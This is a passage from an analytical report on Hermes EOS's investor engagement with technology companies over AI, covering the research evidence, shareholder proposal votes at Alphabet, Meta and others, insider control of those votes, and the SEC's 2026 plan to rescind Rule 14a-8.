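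That other study, *ESG Shareholder Engagement and Downside Risk* (Hoepner, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024), did use EOS's data. EOS may have confused the two. In *A new frontier for stewardship* (2024), Amy D'Eugenio, EOS's sustainability director, cited Hoepner's study and the Göttingen study as academic support for EOS's method, but not Barko's.

Hoepner and colleagues studied whether engagement makes shares less risky. They used value at risk, a measure of how bad a share's losses get on its worst days. After successful engagements, value at risk fell by 9% of a standard deviation relative to similar companies. The effect was small, and it was strongest for environmental topics, mainly climate change. The result matters to pension funds, but they cannot learn from it whether a company began to treat its users or workers better.

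### Why EOS's companies are not a random sample

Hermes EOS compares this kind of research to a drug trial in which engaged companies receive the drug and similar companies are the control group. It says that only its engagement distinguishes the two groups. Random assignment makes that a fair description of a good drug trial, but EOS chooses its companies deliberately, partly by whether dialogue is likely to work. This favours companies that are more likely to change anyway.

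Researchers can match companies on size, industry and profits, but not easily on a new chief executive, a lawsuit or a staff revolt. For example, a researcher who compared Google in 2018 with an equally large and profitable company that had no Project Maven would find that only Google had adopted limits on military AI, and might credit EOS. Barko and colleagues ran a statistical check for this kind of bias and found no sign of it, but such checks depend on good data about how the investor chose its targets.

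Neither of the studies in EOS's disclosure covers its work on AI. The Göttingen researchers published theirs in September 2017, seven months before EOS began its talks on AI. Barko's team used data that end in 2014, on topics that include climate change, public health, labour standards and human rights, but not AI.

Some of the results may still apply to technology companies. Requests for a change in a company's operations or governance were about 16 percentage points less likely to succeed than requests for more disclosure. This fits the Alphabet case, where white papers and tools came before any change to the board. Requests were also less likely to succeed at companies with a large controlling shareholder, fast short-term growth or large cash reserves. Alphabet and Meta have had all three for most of the period since 2018.

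## The AI proposals EOS backed, and the limits of voting

In 2020 EOS co-led a shareholder proposal on Alphabet's human rights risks, using one of its strongest forms of escalation. The proposal lost but won nearly half of the independent votes. EOS has since backed proposals on AI at several other large companies. In 2026 the AI proposals it backed at Alphabet and Meta won at most a third of the independent votes.

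### The 2020 proposal at Alphabet

EOS's parent, Federated Hermes, filed the proposal with NEI Investments, Robeco and The Sustainability Group of Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge. Their talks with Alphabet were a priority for the Investor Alliance for Human Rights, a network whose 170 members represented nearly $4tn. In other joint work on digital rights, EOS joined the Swedish pension funds' call about Meta's human rights policy.

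Christine Chow of EOS and Larisa Ruoff of The Sustainability Group argued for a board committee in Proxy Preview's *Alphabet / Google Needs Board Oversight Committee On Human Rights*. They saw no concrete evidence that Alphabet had an oversight structure with the mandate and expertise to assess the full range of risks, even though its AI tools had spread to finance, healthcare and retail.

The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an American investor coalition, gives the text of the resolution in *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*. The resolution called for a board committee of independent directors with relevant experience. The committee would review how Alphabet's products affect human rights, going beyond what the law requires, and advise on strategic decisions. The board could also add a panel of outside experts.

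Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2020), its official report of the vote, records 102.4m votes for the proposal and 527.2m against, or 16% support. EOS at Federated Hermes estimated that this was roughly 45% of the independent votes, because executives and directors controlled about 53% of all votes.

The 16% is a share of the votes cast. If insiders hold 53 of every 100 votes, other shareholders hold 47. If everyone had voted, support among those other shareholders would have been 34% (16 of 47). For EOS's figure of 45% to be correct, they must have cast only about 29 of their 47 votes.

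They did. According to Alphabet's *DEF 14A* (2020), the document it sent to shareholders before the meeting, there were 764.1m votes in all, of which insiders held about 403.1m. If the insiders cast all of theirs against the proposal, the sum is:

- Independent votes against: 527.2m − 403.1m = 124.1m
- All independent votes: 102.4m + 124.1m = 226.5m, or 29.6% of the votes that existed
- Independent support: 102.4m ÷ 226.5m = 45%

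EOS also said that support passed 50% without the shares of Eric Schmidt, Alphabet's former chair and chief executive. Removing Schmidt's 39.5m votes from those against gives 55%. This adjustment is more debatable because Schmidt had left the board in 2019, though he stayed on as a technical adviser. Both percentages are upper limits, because independent support was lower if any of these people did not vote or voted for the proposal.

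Even so, 45% was a strong result. By the same method, a proposal to nominate a human rights or civil rights expert to the board received only about 25% of independent votes at that meeting. Alphabet widened its audit committee's remit five months later.

### What EOS supported and opposed

EOS explains its recent positions in two reviews of the voting season, *Proposals fall as shareholders adjust to market sea-change* (Adeniyi-Jones and Barnes, 2025) and *Twin-tracks persist in 2026 vote season* (Barnes and El Moufti, 2026). The 2026 positions are those its clients' policies indicated. A dash means that neither review gives the result of the vote.

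| Year | Company | Request | EOS's position | EOS's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Alphabet, Meta | Report on child safety | For | Investors need figures to judge whether protections work | Failed at both |
| 2025 | Canadian companies | Commit to the government's voluntary code on generative AI | Against | Too prescriptive | – |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on the use of external data in AI | For | Shareholders could assess the risks better | 10.2% |
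| 2026 | Walmart | Report on how it addresses the effects of AI and automation on workers | For | In line with client policies, using EOS's principles | – |
| 2026 | Largest Canadian banks | Report on "human first" AI | For | The request was broad and the banks were improving disclosure | – |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on meeting climate goals as AI raises energy demand | For | Disclosure could improve | 7.3% |
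| 2026 | Amazon | The same | For | The same | Failed |
| 2026 | Meta | The same | For | The same | 6.9% |
| 2026 | IBM | Report on its methods to eliminate bias from AI | Against | IBM's practices and past talks with EOS | – |

The Meta percentages come from the company's filed count, reproduced in Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc — Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). The Alphabet figure comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of Alphabet's filings. Barchart's *Amazon.com shareholders back board as Jassy touts AI, AWS growth* reports that Amazon announced at its meeting that the proposal there had been defeated.

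On child safety, EOS wanted numbers that would show results, such as how many underage users a company had detected in a given period. It also wanted Alphabet and Meta to look beyond sexual exploitation to mental health and device addiction. Alphabet's shareholders rejected the request and every other shareholder proposal that year, according to telecomlive.in. The evidence for Meta's vote is weaker. The Bitcoin Pulse (2025), an anonymous blog, put support at fewer than 750m votes, which would be at most about 15% of those cast.

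### When a request is too prescriptive

EOS opposes requests it considers "overly prescriptive", meaning they take too much of the decision away from the company. It generally supported the Canadian code, but objected to proposals that required companies to follow it without first letting their boards study whether that was feasible.

The 2026 proposals at the Canadian banks passed the test. They asked for reports on the use of AI in high-level decisions, risk assessment and lending, which a bank could write without changing how it lends.

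Requests for information are more likely to pass the test than requests for limits. For example, EOS might well have opposed a proposal to bind Google to its old ban on AI for weapons, even though EOS asks companies to set their own "no-go areas". Shareholders can use a report to judge a company, but they need another way to change what it does.

EOS also considers how well a company already handles the issue, and this is harder for outsiders to follow. It treated IBM's existing practices as a reason against the proposal there, but the banks' progress on disclosure as a reason in favour. EOS may have had good grounds for treating them differently, but it gives no detail of what it learned from IBM. The wording may also have mattered, although EOS does not give this as a reason. The IBM proposal concerned eliminating bias, and EOS's 2019 paper had argued that some bias was unavoidable.

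Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM) voted against the Amazon data-centre proposal in 2026 because it saw no significant gaps in the company's management or reporting. EOS, which backed the proposal, thought Amazon's disclosures had room for improvement. NBIM has stricter expectations on severe AI risks, but these evidently do not lead it to support every AI-related proposal.

Support for AI proposals also crosses political lines. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the request on external data at Meta in 2025 and 2026. It asked Meta to report each year on the risks of using data unethically to build AI, what it was doing about them and how it measured success. Meta could leave out confidential information and keep the cost reasonable. The proposal won 9.93% of the vote in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

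NLPC presented the proposal in 2025, arguing that Meta was feeding people's personal images and text into its models without explicit consent, and that better privacy could give the company an advantage over competitors (NLPC, 2025). Both points are close to EOS's arguments about digital rights. EOS backed the 2026 version, so it was evidently willing to support a good request from a group that opposes much of what sustainable investors want.

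### Insider control

No shareholder proposal can pass at Alphabet or Meta if the founders oppose it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin controlled 52.7% of the votes at Alphabet in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg's 3.42bn votes at Meta were about 61% of the total.

Neither company publishes results by type of share, but analysts can estimate them by assuming that insiders voted against every shareholder proposal. For Meta, corpgov's *Meta AGM Results* removes Zuckerberg's votes. For Alphabet, *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* removes all shares with ten votes each, which carried 58.9% of the voting power. A few holders of those shares are neither executives nor directors, so this adjustment is slightly broader than EOS's in 2020.

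| 2026 proposal | Company | Support as voted | Estimate without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on data used in AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on data used in AI | Meta | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Climate goals and data centres | Alphabet | 7.3% | 22.6% |
| Climate goals and data centres | Meta | 6.9% | 22.3% |
| Data protection in AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21.3% |
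| Board oversight of AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Water use and AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Equal votes for all shares | Alphabet | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| End dual-class shares | Meta | 26.5% | 85.2% |

Insider control made these defeats certain, but every AI proposal in the table would have failed even without the insiders' votes. Most other shareholders who voted opposed the AI proposals, though they overwhelmingly supported ending the founders' extra votes. EOS therefore has to persuade other investors as well as the founders.

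The vote at Amazon, which has no dual-class shares, helps confirm this. The data-centre request received 23.2% support there in 2025, when a group of Amazon employees led it, according to ICCR's *Amazon 2025 shareholder proposals* (2025). That is almost the same as the 2026 estimates for Alphabet and Meta when insiders' votes are excluded.

Support for the proposal on board oversight of AI at Alphabet was especially low compared with the 45% in 2020. One reason may be that Alphabet had already created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025, which it cited in opposing the 2026 proposal. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the proposal with getting the company to act before the vote, but does not show that Alphabet created the committee in response.

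Insiders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in the past five years and the latest support, counting insiders' votes, was below 15%. Shareholders voted on the data proposals at Alphabet and Meta in 2025 and 2026, and support stayed below 15%, so both companies could probably exclude them in 2027, even though about a third of the independent votes supported them. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* says that the Alphabet proposal can return, but it misstates when the 15% threshold applies.

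### Private developers and fewer proposals

Voting gives EOS no direct influence over AI developers that are not listed on a stock market. OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they released ChatGPT and Claude. EOS could press their listed investors, such as Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, which invested in Anthropic, but those companies did not necessarily control what the developers did.

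Shareholders at listed American companies are voting on fewer proposals. EOS's clients had 404 to vote on in the first half of 2026, down from 473 a year earlier. Barnes and El Moufti say that US regulatory changes led to more proposals being withdrawn, settled through negotiation or excluded.

Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, whether they would object. The main change came in November 2025, when the staff stopped judging most of these requests, though they would still send a "no objection" letter to a company that gave its reasons. In August 2026 they said they would stop sending those letters too, according to Skadden's *SEC Staff Withdraws From the Shareholder Proposal Process* (2026). Companies must still tell the SEC and the shareholder why they are excluding a proposal.

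Average support for shareholder proposals nevertheless rose from 24.3% in 2025 to 27.9% in 2026. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) takes these figures from Broadridge, a firm that processes shareholder votes. Support for AI proposals did not rise similarly. Support for the data request moved from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.3% to 12.2% at Alphabet. Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023) shows higher support for two earlier requests, with 17.0% for more disclosure about its algorithms and 18.0% for a human rights assessment of targeted advertising.

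The higher average may partly reflect which proposals reached a vote. Shareholders voted on 47% fewer environmental and social proposals, which often win less support than proposals on corporate governance. If shareholders voted on 100 governance proposals that each won 35% and 100 social proposals that each won 15%, the average would be 25%. Removing half the social proposals would raise it to about 28%, even if every investor voted the same way on the rest.

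### The plan to rescind Rule 14a-8

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. Under the proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's governing documents would determine the role of shareholder proposals.

The SEC argues that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency. A representative of its chairman, Paul Atkins, also said that the rule infringes state laws, according to Ballotpedia. The SEC estimates that abolishing the rule would save about $39.6m a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal.

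Atkins had already argued in July that the process did not need SEC staff. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Chairman Signals Reassessment of Rule 14a-8 Regime*, his evidence was that companies excluded proposals at similar rates to earlier years and shareholders filed only six lawsuits over exclusions. This reasonably supports leaving disputes to companies and courts, but it is weaker support for abolishing the rule, because the rule still bound companies throughout that season.

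Investors mainly object that state law offers no ready replacement. No US state requires boards to publish shareholder proposals in company documents, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. More than a dozen state treasurers told the SEC that the changes would make companies less accountable. Ceres, which works with investors on sustainability, also urged the SEC to withdraw the plan, saying that shareholders rely on the rule to start useful dialogue with companies.

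In *Lobby Day*, a set of arguments for opponents of the plan, McRitchie (2026) adds that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. McRitchie cites research that associates passing a governance proposal with a 1.3% gain in a company's share price beyond what the market would predict. This research is relevant to the rule as a whole but has little bearing on AI proposals, which seldom come close to passing.

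Many investors vote in advance by authorising management to cast their votes. The SEC also wants to let management use those votes against a proposal that the company left out of its voting papers but a shareholder raises at the meeting, unless the investor has ticked a box to forbid it.

The public comment period closed on 20 November. As of 1 December the SEC had not adopted the plan, but McRitchie thought a final vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. If the SEC abolishes the rule, EOS could lose the route it used at Alphabet in 2020, unless state law or a company's bylaws provides another.

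EOS's clients could still vote against directors, but insiders can outvote them in those elections too. At Meta's 2026 meeting, the director John Elkann kept his seat with 82.7% of the votes, but he won an estimated 44.6% when Zuckerberg's votes are excluded.
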